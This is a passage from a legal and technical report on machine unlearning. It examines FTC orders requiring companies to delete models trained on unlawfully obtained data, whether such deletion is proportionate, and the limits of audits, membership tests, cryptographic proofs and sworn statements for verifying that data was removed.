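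Retraining might not work even for a developer that could afford it, because the new model could learn the song again from copies the developer missed. A licence covers the existing model and avoids the search for copies, so for a single song it would usually be the cheapest way to comply. However, the owner can refuse to grant one, and a developer facing an injunction has little power to negotiate the price.

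## FTC orders to delete models

An FTC deletion order applies to a model because of the data the company used to make it, so changing the weights later would not take the model outside the order. A developer can answer an erasure request or a copyright injunction by showing that nobody can recover the phone number or song at issue from its model, but that evidence would not help against an FTC order.

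The FTC orders companies to delete models to take away what they gained. When the FTC announced its 2023 case against the home security camera maker Ring, Samuel Levine, head of its consumer protection bureau, said the order made clear that "putting profit over privacy doesn't pay".

### What the orders cover

The remedy dates from 2019, when the FTC acted against Cambridge Analytica over data that an app called GSRApp had collected from Facebook users. The FTC's *Final Order* requires the company to destroy the data and any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from it.

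Later orders use the term "Affected Work Product" for the models a company must destroy. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, applies the term to models developed with biometric data, including photographs, from users of its Ever app. Two other orders enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Wiley Rein's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022) describes the order against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-management app for children. The order against Edmodo, an online education platform, is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023). Ring's terms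 are in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023).

| Order | Data | Models the company must destroy | Deadline for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data collected through GSRApp | Any that originated wholly or partly from the data | 10 days after the order takes effect |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Biometric data from users of the Ever app | Any developed wholly or partly using the data | 90 days |
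| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected through the Kurbo programme | Any developed wholly or partly using the data | 90 days |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Children's data collected without authorisation from a parent or school | Any developed wholly or partly using the data | 90 days |
| Ring, 2023 | Videos from before March 2018 that staff reviewed and annotated | Any that Ring can reasonably identify as developed wholly or partly from that review and annotation | 90 days |

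All five orders make an exception for material that the law requires the company to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit. JD Supra confirms this for WW and Kurbo. Only Ring's order also makes an exception for models if deleting them is technically infeasible. Each company must give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it has deleted the models. Everalbum must also describe anything it keeps for legal reasons, name the law or order that requires this, and swear to a second statement once it has deleted that material too. After a year, Everalbum must send the FTC a compliance report, which the FTC promised to publish, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

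Everalbum's order imposed a broader duty to delete models than to delete data. The company had to delete the photographs of users who had deactivated their accounts, but could keep everyone else's. It could also keep face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a picture of a face, for any user who consented within 90 days. The definition of Affected Work Product, which covers the models, has no such exception. If every user had consented in time, Everalbum could have kept all the embeddings but would still have had to destroy the models.

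The WW/Kurbo definition seems equally strict. It covers models built with personal information from children in the programme, whether or not their parents later consented. The FTC (2022) described the duty more narrowly, as covering work product that used "data illegally collected from children", although it said the companies could keep the data itself if they obtained parental consent. Edmodo's order, a year later, used a narrower definition that covers only data collected without consent or school authorisation. But later consent would probably not exempt an Edmodo model from deletion either, because the order defines parental consent as consent obtained before the company collects the data.

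In 2023 the FTC also settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops. According to the FTC, the company must delete the images it collected and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its photographs and videos, and 60 days to identify the recipients and instruct them to delete their copies. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for five years, so training a new model on other data would not let it resume sooner.

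### Whether an unlearned model is still covered

If a company built a model partly with the data in question, editing the weights doesn't change that, so the edited model remains Affected Work Product under the definitions in the Everalbum, WW/Kurbo and Edmodo orders. The Cambridge Analytica order leads to the same result, because the edited model still originated in part from the Facebook data. An output filter has even less effect, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

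A mathematical bound on unlearning does not solve this problem, because it limits how far the edited model can differ from a retrained one, while these definitions depend on how the company made the model. A company could argue that the definitions should be read according to their purpose, and that a model statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one retains no benefit from the data for the FTC to take away. That argument is reasonable but risky to rely on. Under its agreement with the FTC, Everalbum cannot use any outside understanding or interpretation to vary the order's terms, so informal encouragement from an FTC lawyer would not have protected it. An executive would also have to swear that the company had deleted a model it was still selling in edited form.

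Exact unlearning is more likely to satisfy an FTC deletion order. If a company had used SISA and all the wrongly obtained data was in one shard, it could destroy and retrain that shard's model, and nothing in the new system would be Affected Work Product. A company could also return to weights it saved before it first used the data. For example, a company that trained a general vision model on licensed pictures and then adapted it with users' photographs would lose the adapted model but could keep the general one.

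The company can retrain to obtain a new model, but it must still destroy the old one. The new model must also be independent of the old one. If the company trains it to imitate the old model's outputs, or uses the old model to label its new photographs, the FTC could say that the new model was developed in part using the same data. This seriously limits distillation as a remedy, even though distillation removes information better than most edits do.

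Some orders also prohibit companies from benefiting from the data. Cambridge Analytica may not receive "any benefit" from the Facebook data or from anything that originated in it. WW, Kurbo and Edmodo may not benefit from children's data they had already collected unless they obtain the required consent. Even if an edited model somehow fell outside the definition of Affected Work Product, a company that sold it might still be benefiting from the data.

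### Wording that leaves room for substitutes

Ring's order is the most lenient of those in the table. It covers only models developed from employees' "review and annotation" of old videos, so a model trained on videos that nobody had annotated falls outside it. The order also applies only to models that Ring has identified as affected or reasonably could identify. That condition is sensible for a large company with years of experiments, but it could reward poor record-keeping, because a company that cannot tell which videos went into which model has less to delete.

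The exception for technical infeasibility does not offer machine unlearning as an alternative to deletion. To use the exception, Ring's chief executive must name each model the company keeps, certify under penalty of perjury that deleting it is infeasible, and give a reasonable explanation. Deleting a model stored on the company's own server is easy, so the exception makes more sense for copies out of its reach, such as those on customers' devices. The exception does not mention expense, and a company that qualified could keep the model without filtering or editing it.

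An order against X-Mode, a location data broker later called Outlogic, comes closer to accepting a substitute for deletion. According to the FTC, the company must destroy its location data and any products developed from it unless it obtains consent or ensures that the data "has been deidentified or rendered non-sensitive". On that description, changing the data might let the company keep the products too. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data* interprets the proposed order more strictly. It says the exception covers only the location data, and the company must separately destroy models and derived data. Even under the broader interpretation, a company without consent would have to persuade the FTC that editing a model built with the original records was equivalent to de-identifying the data.

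The FTC does not always demand that companies delete models. At about the same time as the Ring case, it proposed an order against Ring's parent company, Amazon, over children's recordings made by its voice assistant, Alexa. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023), the order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and barred it from using such data to train its algorithms. Ring had to destroy existing models, whereas the Alexa order focused on the data and its future use. The FTC therefore chooses whether to seek model deletion, even when it finds that a company misused data.

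### The FTC's legal authority

No statute specifically authorises the FTC to order the deletion of a model, so it relies on its general powers to stop unfair or deceptive practices, either by issuing an order itself or by asking a federal court for an injunction. In cases involving children's data, it can also invoke COPPA. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, notes that no court had yet ruled on whether these powers extend to model deletion.

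The orders are weak precedents because nobody contested them. Everalbum, WW, Edmodo and Ring all settled. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not respond to the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. A judge who approves an order that both sides have agreed to does not have to decide whether the FTC could have won it at trial.

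A company that did go to trial would probably cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The Supreme Court held there that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC seek injunctions in court, does not let it recover money for past violations. In a 2025 Jotwell review of Wilf-Townsend's article, Margot Kaminski explains that he thinks the FTC can still seek model deletion after this ruling, because a deletion order requires future conduct and no payment and so can count as an ordinary injunction.

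The FTC has justified deleting models as a way to take away past gains. A company could therefore argue that such an order is the remedy the Supreme Court disallowed, except that it takes a model instead of money. The FTC's best answer would be that selling the model continues the wrong, because each sale exploits data the company had no right to use. That answer is strong for a face-recognition model built mostly from users' photographs, but weaker for a language model in which the data made no noticeable difference.

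### Deletion under the present FTC

The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson. In March 2026 Mark Meador, another commissioner, said that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Meador did not rule out any remedy but wanted one that would "actually solve the problem". They point to two recent settlements that require no data deletion: one with Disney, which paid $10 million over alleged violations of children's privacy rules, and one with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match.

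The OkCupid case closely resembles case C. The FTC alleged that OkCupid violated its own privacy policy in 2014 by giving users' photographs, locations and demographic data to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which one of OkCupid's founders had invested. The settlement, described in Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*, forbids OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles personal information. OkCupid paid nothing, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

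Clarifai deleted the models anyway, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs, and nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai had received the photographs twelve years earlier. It did not say how long the models had been in operation, and it is not known whether other companies still use models derived from them.

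The FTC has also withdrawn an existing order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. After reopening the case, it concluded that the complaint did not support a violation of the FTC Act and that keeping the order would unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). The case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not how Rytr had obtained its training data. Everalbum's agreement also allows the FTC to modify or set aside its order, so a company could ask the FTC to amend a deletion order so that unlearning is enough. The company would need more than the Rytr decision to support its request, because training on data obtained by deceit would still be a violation.

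Little evidence so far suggests that the FTC treats unlearning as a compromise between deletion and leniency. The deletion provisions for Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring mention neither unlearning nor retraining, and the OkCupid and Disney settlements do not require the companies to remove data. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (International Business Times, October 2026) reported a consumer protection investigation of two leading language-model developers. The investigation reportedly concerns safety incidents, so it may not lead to any order about training data.

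### Is deletion out of proportion?

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful. The orders' definitions apply regardless of how much the data contributed, what the model is worth, or whether the company knew it was doing wrong. Ordinary disgorgement is more limited, because a court that orders a fraudster to hand over profits must link those profits to the fraud and keep the amount in proportion to them. Wilf-Townsend argues that neither requirement supports destroying a whole model when the wrongly obtained data was a tiny and unremarkable part of a huge dataset.

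He accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's past cases, but he worries about private plaintiffs seeking the same remedy against much larger models. A claim worth little in damages could then threaten a company's most valuable asset, and the company might settle for far more than the claim is worth. He proposes that courts consider how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Even if that share was small, deletion could still be appropriate, depending on the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and to third parties, and alternatives such as unlearning and filtering.

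Model deletion can be defended as a deterrent because the FTC can impose little else. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes that Everalbum owed no money unless it broke the order. The court suspended Edmodo's $6 million penalty on the basis of the company's sworn financial statements. A company that expects to keep its model and pay nothing when the FTC catches it has good reason to use data without permission. Kaminski suggests in her Jotwell review that FTC commissioners may have developed model deletion partly to replace the monetary remedies they were losing. She also doubts that courts should have to estimate how much value the unlawful data added, since deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on the harm.

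Deterrence justifies only a penalty large enough to make the violation unprofitable. Beyond that point, destroying a useful model mainly hurts its customers. Deletion also deters unevenly, because a company with a cheap model and a lot of stolen data loses little, while one that overlooked a few files it should not have used in an expensive dataset could lose a great deal of money.

Christina Lee argues that the FTC has used one name for two remedies: taking away a model because its training data was unlawful, and taking a model out of use because it harms people, much like a product recall. Rite Aid's order does both, because the FTC objected both to how the company had used face recognition on its customers and to the data behind it.

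A manufacturer or regulator can respond to a dangerous product with a warning, a repair, a halt to production or refunds, depending on the danger. If the FTC is concerned about what a model does, a filter or an edit may be a sufficient repair. For example, if a chatbot reveals customers' addresses, blocking those answers removes much of the danger. But unlearning does not fix every harmful behavior. If a face-recognition system wrongly identifies shoppers as thieves, making it forget some photographs could make it even less accurate.

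Christina Lee also warns that deletion may leave the wrongdoer unaffected and hurt others, because one company often collects the data, another trains the model and many more build products on it. The OkCupid case shows the first problem. OkCupid allegedly deceived its users, but Clarifai had the models, so ordering OkCupid to delete its own models would have achieved nothing. The FTC would have needed to order Clarifai to delete them or, as with Rite Aid, require OkCupid to instruct third parties to do so.

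### An example with numbers

Suppose a company spends $100 million training a language model, and 0.1 per cent of the training text is customers' private messages that it had promised not to use. If all the training text was equally useful, the messages account for $100,000 of that spending.

A new training run without the messages would cost about $99.9 million. If it took 150 days and the FTC ordered deletion within 90, the company would have no model for 60 days. If the model earned $5 million in profit every 30 days, the company would lose another $10 million. The FTC could avoid this gap by letting the company use the old model until the new one was ready. Or it could accept an edit, which might cost $500,000, and also require the company to pay $1.5 million.

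Companies do not expect the FTC to catch every violation. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, a company deciding whether to use the messages should compare its gain with a tenth of each cost.

| Remedy | Cost if caught | Expected cost | Expected cost divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after 90 days, then a new model | $109.9 million | $10.99 million | About 110 |
| Retraining, with the old model in use meanwhile | $99.9 million | $9.99 million | About 100 |
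| Unlearning alone | $0.5 million | $50,000 | 0.5 |
| Unlearning and a payment of $1.5 million | $2 million | $200,000 | 2 |

On these assumptions, unlearning alone is too lenient because the company can still expect to profit. Deletion and retraining cost about a hundred times the gain. Unlearning with a payment is the most sensible remedy in the table, since the payment removes the profit and the edit reduces the risk that the model will reveal a message. If the edit is imperfect, the payment still removes the profit, but customers remain exposed to some risk.

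The result changes if the messages were unusually valuable. If they taught the model to handle customer complaints, and this skill accounts for a tenth of the model's value, the gain is $10 million. That roughly equals the expected cost of retraining, and a payment of $1.5 million is far too small. The proportion of tainted data is therefore a poor guide to whether deletion is excessive. A court would need to know what the data contributed, or at least what the company would have paid for similar data with permission. That price is often easier to establish, and it limits the gain if the company could have bought a substitute.

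The FTC may be unable to impose the most sensible remedy in the table. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation involving this kind of deception. COPPA allows civil penalties, but only in cases about children. Ring agreed to a monetary judgment in a settlement, so the FTC did not have to bring an administrative case and then sue for money under another section of the Act. A company that wants to keep its model has a reason to accept similar terms. If it refuses, the FTC may have to choose between deletion and a remedy that lets the company keep its gain.

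### Case C

In case C, a photo-storage company misled its users and trained a face-recognition model on their photos. If the FTC imposes an order like Everalbum's, the company must destroy the model within 90 days and swear that it has done so. A filter that stops the model from identifying the deceived users would not be enough, because it leaves the whole model in place. Editing the model to reduce the influence of their photos would not be enough either, because the company would still have developed the edited model partly with those photos.

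The company can train a replacement on photographs it obtained lawfully. It should start from random weights or from a version saved before it used any of the users' pictures, and should not use the old model to train the new one. Everalbum's order also requires the company to give users clear notice and get their express consent before it trains a face-recognition model on their biometric data again. If too few users agree, the company will have to license other photographs or leave the business.

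Deletion is a proportionate remedy here because the users' photographs presumably supplied most of the model's value, the company obtained them by deceit, and a specialised face-recognition model is fairly cheap to replace. Wilf-Townsend's objection would be much stronger if the company had trained mainly on licensed pictures and included a few hundred users' photographs by mistake. The FTC could then reasonably accept an edit to the model and a payment instead, but it would have to write those terms into the order.

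It is less certain that the FTC would seek deletion today. Judging by the OkCupid settlement, it might only require the company in case C to stop misleading its users, although OkCupid, unlike that company, had not trained the models itself. Without a deletion clause, the company could keep its face-recognition model unedited. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so users who wanted more would have to find a claim under another law.

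## Verifying that the data was removed

A company that destroys a model under an FTC order must swear that it has done so. A developer that edits a model after an erasure request will also want to assure the person that their data is gone. An unlearning certificate is a statement or proof of this kind. Whether a court or regulator should rely on one depends on what it certifies, because a true certificate can still leave the relevant legal question open.

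### What a certificate could claim

Suppose the developer in case A edits its model and certifies that it has "removed" the phone number. "Removed" could mean any of three things.

| Claim | What the developer would be certifying in case A |
|---|---|
| Procedure | It ran a named method on the model, with the pages that carry the number as the forget set |
| Disclosure | Nobody can get the number from the model by any means reasonably likely to be used |
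| Equivalence | The model is as if it had never been trained on those pages |

None of these claims guarantees the others. The developer could run gradient ascent exactly as described and leave the number recoverable. It could also retrain the model but fail to remove one page containing the number from the training data, and the new model might then disclose it.

The legal duties also require proof of different things. Under an FTC deletion order, the company has to prove that it followed a procedure, destroying the old model and building any new one without the data. The EDPB's test for anonymity depends on what the model discloses, and a dispute over whether an edited model still contains a song would in practice depend on that too. The EDPB's draft condition that unlearning must "guarantee deletion" is closest to equivalence, the researchers' definition of unlearning.

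### Why weights cannot show what data was used

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining the finished weights cannot verify a claim of equivalence, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

Different batches of data can change a model in the same way. For example, a very small model might have one weight, w, which it uses as its guess for every number in the dataset. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient on a batch is w minus the batch's average. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, a batch containing 2 and 6 moves w to 2, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5, because the averages are the same. If the owner of the 6 later asks for its removal, nobody can tell from the weight whether the developer trained on that number.

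The general argument runs as follows:

1. Each training step depends on the data only through the average gradient of a batch.
2. Two different batches can have the same average gradient, or gradients so similar that the difference is no larger than ordinary computing error.
3. In the history of a training run, one can therefore replace every batch that contains a disputed item with a batch that lacks it and has almost the same gradient. The weights at each step stay as they were.
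4. The result is a possible history of training without the item, and it ends in the same model.
5. The same weights are therefore consistent with the developer having used the item and with its not having used it. If unlearning only meant arriving at weights that training without the item could produce, a developer could claim success without changing the model.

A training log cannot prove that the data was removed. It records the weights at intervals and the batches used between them, so an inspector can repeat a step and compare the result with the log. The inspector has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. A log that passes therefore proves only that the recorded history is possible. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer's only auditable claim is that it used a particular algorithm, which must be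 designed so that outsiders can check its use.

This argument concerns what is possible in principle. It is less clear how often suitable replacement batches exist for a large model. Thudi and colleagues found them for standard models and datasets, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call that strategy unrealistic in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. Even without any substitution, a regulator would face much the same difficulty, because two honest retraining runs differ by chance and the effect of a single web page is probably far smaller than that difference.

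The argument does not refute the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning. That definition compares the probabilities of outcomes over many runs, so a single finished model can neither satisfy nor violate it. A developer that relies on a certified method must also prove that it ran the method.

Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder could return a spare and leave the castle alone. That may or may not satisfy a legal duty. In case A, the person wants the number gone, whichever page it came from, so its appearance on a second page doesn't justify keeping it. A photo-storage company like the one in case C might have a better argument if it had licensed a picture identical to a user's upload, but it would still have to explain which of the two it had trained on.

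### What a regulator can learn from a finished model

A regulator that receives only a model's weights can test whether the model outputs the data. If the model reproduces a whole song, the song is in the weights.

A negative result is much harder to interpret. The developer may have retrained the model or hidden the information with an edit, or the model may never have retained the information. A model's weights are therefore better evidence that a developer failed to remove data than that it complied.

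In case C, the file would be almost useless, because the company could have trained its face-recognition model on users' photographs without leaving a detectable trace of any photograph. The evidence would have to come from the company's storage, training records and staff.

### What a clean test result is worth

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of test for verifying unlearning. Behavioural tests examine a model's responses, while parametric tests examine its weights or quantities calculated from them. Behavioural tests are easier to arrange because the developer does not have to hand over the model.

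The most common test for removal is a membership inference test. Models usually have a lower loss on items they trained on than on similar items they have never seen. The tester measures the model's loss on the disputed item and compares it with the losses expected if the model had trained on the item and if it had not. After a successful removal, the result should resemble the result for an unseen item.

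Such tests can miss a great deal. Take one that detects retained data 10 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of data that the model does not retain. A regulator initially thinks it equally likely that the model retains an item or does not. The test then comes back clean, which happens with a probability of 0.90 if the model retains the item and 0.99 if it does not:

P(retained, given a clean result) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.476

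A clean result lowers the regulator's suspicion that the data remains from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent, whereas an alarm would have raised it to about 91 per cent. A developer that offers a clean result from this test as proof of removal is therefore offering very weak evidence, even though the test's false alarm rate is only 1 per cent.

Bringing the suspicion below 5 per cent would take 31 independent clean results. Repeating the test on one phone number would not provide them, because it would give much the same answer each time. The test is more informative when the forget set is large. If a company claims to have removed the influence of 1,000 photographs, the test should flag about 100 of them if the model retains them all and about 10 if it retains none. If the results for different photographs are mostly independent, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.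 Membership tests are therefore far more useful for a publisher's catalogue or a company's whole user base than for one person's request.

The person making the request also has little to compare the result with, because data owners, as Zhang and colleagues point out, do not have the retrained model that would show what a normal score looks like. Some tests avoid this difficulty by having the owner add a hidden pattern to some records before training. A model trained on those records reacts to the pattern in a distinctive way, and the owner checks whether the reaction disappears after the claimed removal. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, object that this can verify the removal only of records somebody marked beforehand. The marks can also make the model less accurate or less secure, and they may stop working if the developer later fine-tunes the model or prunes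 some of its weights. The person in case A marked nothing, because they did not know that anyone would train a model on their number.

Xue and colleagues report that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, so a developer can publish only the results it likes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dishonest providers can pass existing checks while keeping information they claim to have removed.

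### When the answers change and the model does not

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu measured how often tests of a model's outputs indicate that data was removed when it was not. They used image classifiers, including one that recognises faces. Some requests were to remove a whole category or person, and others a random tenth of the training pictures.

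For requests to remove a category, the researchers changed only the final layer, which turns the model's internal description of a picture into an answer. For requests to remove individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and replaced its answers to those pictures. In both cases, the part of the model that had learned from the data stayed as it was. Three tests based on outputs nevertheless accepted 97.0 per cent of the category submissions and 97.7 per cent of the individual-picture submissions. One measured accuracy, one was a membership test, and one compared the model's answers before and after.

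The result is expected, since an output filter works by replacing certain answers. It means a regulator who tests only outputs cannot tell a weight edit from a filter, which matters wherever the law treats them differently.

Zhou and colleagues propose a test of the model's internal activations. The verifier runs the original and the edited model on the pictures to be forgotten and checks for four changes:

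- different units respond most strongly to a picture
- the model's internal description of the picture moves
- the pictures with the most similar descriptions are no longer the same ones
- the description fits less well among others of its category

Any update can cause such changes, so the verifier also measures them on pictures the model was supposed to keep. It then shuffles pictures between the two groups many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The model passes only if at least two of the four changes are clearly concentrated in the pictures to be forgotten.

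On average across the methods and datasets, this test correctly distinguished genuine unlearning runs from fake ones 98.9 per cent of the time for categories and 94.9 per cent for individual pictures. It rejected 99.5 and 99.8 per cent, respectively, of the fake submissions that had passed the other tests. It was worse at detecting partial removal. When Zhou and colleagues removed only three quarters of the requested data, the test still passed 84.2 per cent of the models for categories and 64.7 per cent for individual pictures.

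The verifier needs both models and a trusted way to run them that exposes their internal activations, but it does not need to see the weights. The method has not yet been extended to generative models such as chatbots. The fake submissions were designed to fool tests of outputs, so the rejection rates are weaker evidence of how well the method would catch a provider that designs its edit to pass the internal test.

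A more basic limitation is that the test detects whether an unlearning operation took place, not whether it worked. In its accuracy figures, any approximate method that the developer actually ran counts as genuine unlearning. One such method, SCRUB, alternates between raising the loss on the data to be forgotten and lowering it on the rest. The internal test accepted SCRUB as genuine about 99 per cent of the time when it was used to remove categories and 95 per cent when it was used to remove individual pictures, but methods of this type did very badly in an audit of how much they leave behind.

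### Auditing the method

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, carried out that audit over many runs. In each run, they randomly chose half of a set of candidate batches and trained a model on that half and the data outside the set, leaving out the other half. They then applied the unlearning method to the chosen half. The auditor tried to tell from the resulting model which candidate batches it had been trained on.

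If unlearning works well, the auditor can do little better than guess. If the auditor is right too often, the success rate gives a lower bound on ε, the number that limits how far unlearning may differ from retraining. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds, consistent with their proofs. Methods without one, including gradient ascent and further training on the retained data, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. An ε of 50 allows some outcome to be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so it provides no useful guarantee.

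Such an audit can refute a developer's claim but cannot prove it. A low bound may mean that the method is good or that this auditor missed the difference. The auditor also has to be able to train models and unlearn data repeatedly, and in this design knows the starting weights and the order of the data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did this with a standard set of small images and Shakespeare's text. The developer of a leading chatbot could have its method audited only on a small model, and the result might not hold for the large one.

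### Evidence that the developer produces

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the developer produce evidence for the person who requested removal. For each text, the developer calculates how much less likely the edited model is to produce it than the original, averaged over the tokens on a logarithmic scale. If this gap is large for the texts to be forgotten and small for the others, the developer can show that it treated the requested data differently. They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. None combined such evidence with thorough forgetting, good performance on other questions and resistance to outsiders trying to detect what had been removed.

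Their solution is to train the edited model until the gap reaches a chosen size. They use 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before. This produces clear evidence, but the training optimises the same number that is used as evidence. Because the developer trains for a large gap directly, the gap shows only that the training succeeded, whereas it would be informative if it were a by-product of removal.

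In the second part of the method, the original model drafts every answer, and a program uses the gap to detect and reject drafts containing material meant to be forgotten. This keeps the answers fluent, but the unedited model stays in use. A developer could truthfully certify excellent scores for forgetting and evidence while the phone number remained in the weights of the model in use. The certificate would then describe a sophisticated output filter and should be evaluated on that basis.

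Evidence that data was removed can also compromise privacy. If outsiders can detect that a model handles someone's data differently, they can infer that the data was once in the training set and that the person asked for its removal. It is therefore safer to give the evidence to the person or an auditor than to make it public.

### Cryptographic proofs

If people cannot tell from the finished model what data went into it, a developer can try to prove how it trained the model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for this that relies on two cryptographic tools.

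A developer can commit to a file without revealing it by publishing a hash of the file. Substituting another file later would change the hash. A succinct proof lets someone show that they ran a calculation correctly on the committed files, and the person checking the proof doesn't have to see the files or trust whoever ran the calculation.

In Eisenhofer and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the model, the training data, a list of deleted records and some technical information about the state of training. Each time it updates the model, it proves that it used the agreed training or unlearning procedure and that no record on the deletion list is in the training data. Deleted records stay on the list permanently, and a person who asked for deletion receives a separate proof that their record is on it. Somebody must also check the proof for every later update, or the developer could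 put the record back. An auditor could do this for all users.

The calculations are slow. The proof of training took about four and a half minutes for a linear regression trained on 100 records with ten numbers each, and 24 minutes for a neural network with four hidden neurons. Proving the deletion of ten records from the regression model took the following times:

| Unlearning method | Time to create the proof |
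|---|---|
| Retraining without the records | 4 min 58 s |
| Subtracting the updates the records had caused | 2 min 18 s |
| Gradient ascent on the records | 53 s |

Gradient ascent is the unlearning method that takes the least computation to prove, but it is also one of the least reliable. Even a flawless cryptographic proof would show only that the developer ran the agreed procedure correctly, not that the procedure removed the data. A court offered such a proof should ask which procedure it covers before considering how secure the cryptography is.

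Later systems are faster but still far too slow for a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites one that takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer proves what loss a model has on a given text, rather than how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of measurements for the main operations, so a complete run could take longer. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

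This would suit case A quite well. After the developer had committed to the weights, the auditor could ask for the loss on a sentence containing the real phone number and on 99 copies with invented numbers. For one of the smaller models, the proofs would take roughly an hour and a half. If the loss for the real number were neither unusually high nor unusually low, that would be good evidence about how the committed weights treat that sentence, and the developer would not have to reveal the weights. Other prompts or further training might still recover the number, and the test would prove nothing about which data the developer had used.

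### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot tamper with, and sign a statement of which program ran. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe this as an alternative to their proofs. The developer would train the model and unlearn the data inside the protected area, then give the user the signed statement.

Running the training in protected hardware avoids the slowest part of the cryptography, but everyone then has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way around the protection. Eisenhofer and colleagues also note that such hardware has limited memory and is difficult to use with graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training. The hardware has improved since 2022, and Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips have a protected mode. Even so, to prove that certain data was never used, a developer would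 have to run the entire training process in protected hardware, which for a leading model would take months on many thousands of chips.

### What remains outside any proof

Both techniques prove facts about the files and programs that a developer declares, but they cannot show that it has declared everything. A company could keep the old model on another server or the deleted photographs in a backup. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not solve the related problem of proving that the model answering users is the one the company committed to. Other researchers have developed separate proofs for that.

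Copies within the declared data are also a problem. If the developer deletes a record and later adds the same text under a new identifier, the system treats it as new. The developer might do this to cheat, or because another user submitted the same text in good faith. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to flag records that affect training in a very similar way to the deleted one. It also lets anyone verify how batches were selected, so the developer cannot choose them. But Wang, Wu and colleagues accept that no protocol can stop a company that holds the data from secretly passing it to someone else.

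To prove what went into a model, a commitment must also exist before training starts. Developers of existing models generally have no such commitments, and a hash they publish now shows only which files they chose to present.

### Sworn statements and penalties

When a fact can't be verified mathematically, the law relies on people who can be punished for lying about it. The FTC's deletion orders require statements under penalty of perjury, and the *Bartz* settlement requires written certification to the authors' lawyers. In the United States, a person who knowingly makes a false statement under penalty of perjury can go to prison for up to five years. A company that violates a final FTC order risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation.

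A sworn statement can cover facts that cannot be proved. An executive can swear that the company has searched its backups, holds no other copy of the model and has given none to anyone else. Before signing, a sensible executive will ask engineers for written confirmation, which creates records and witnesses. An engineer who knows of a forgotten copy then has a chance to mention it, and a former employee can expose a lie years later.

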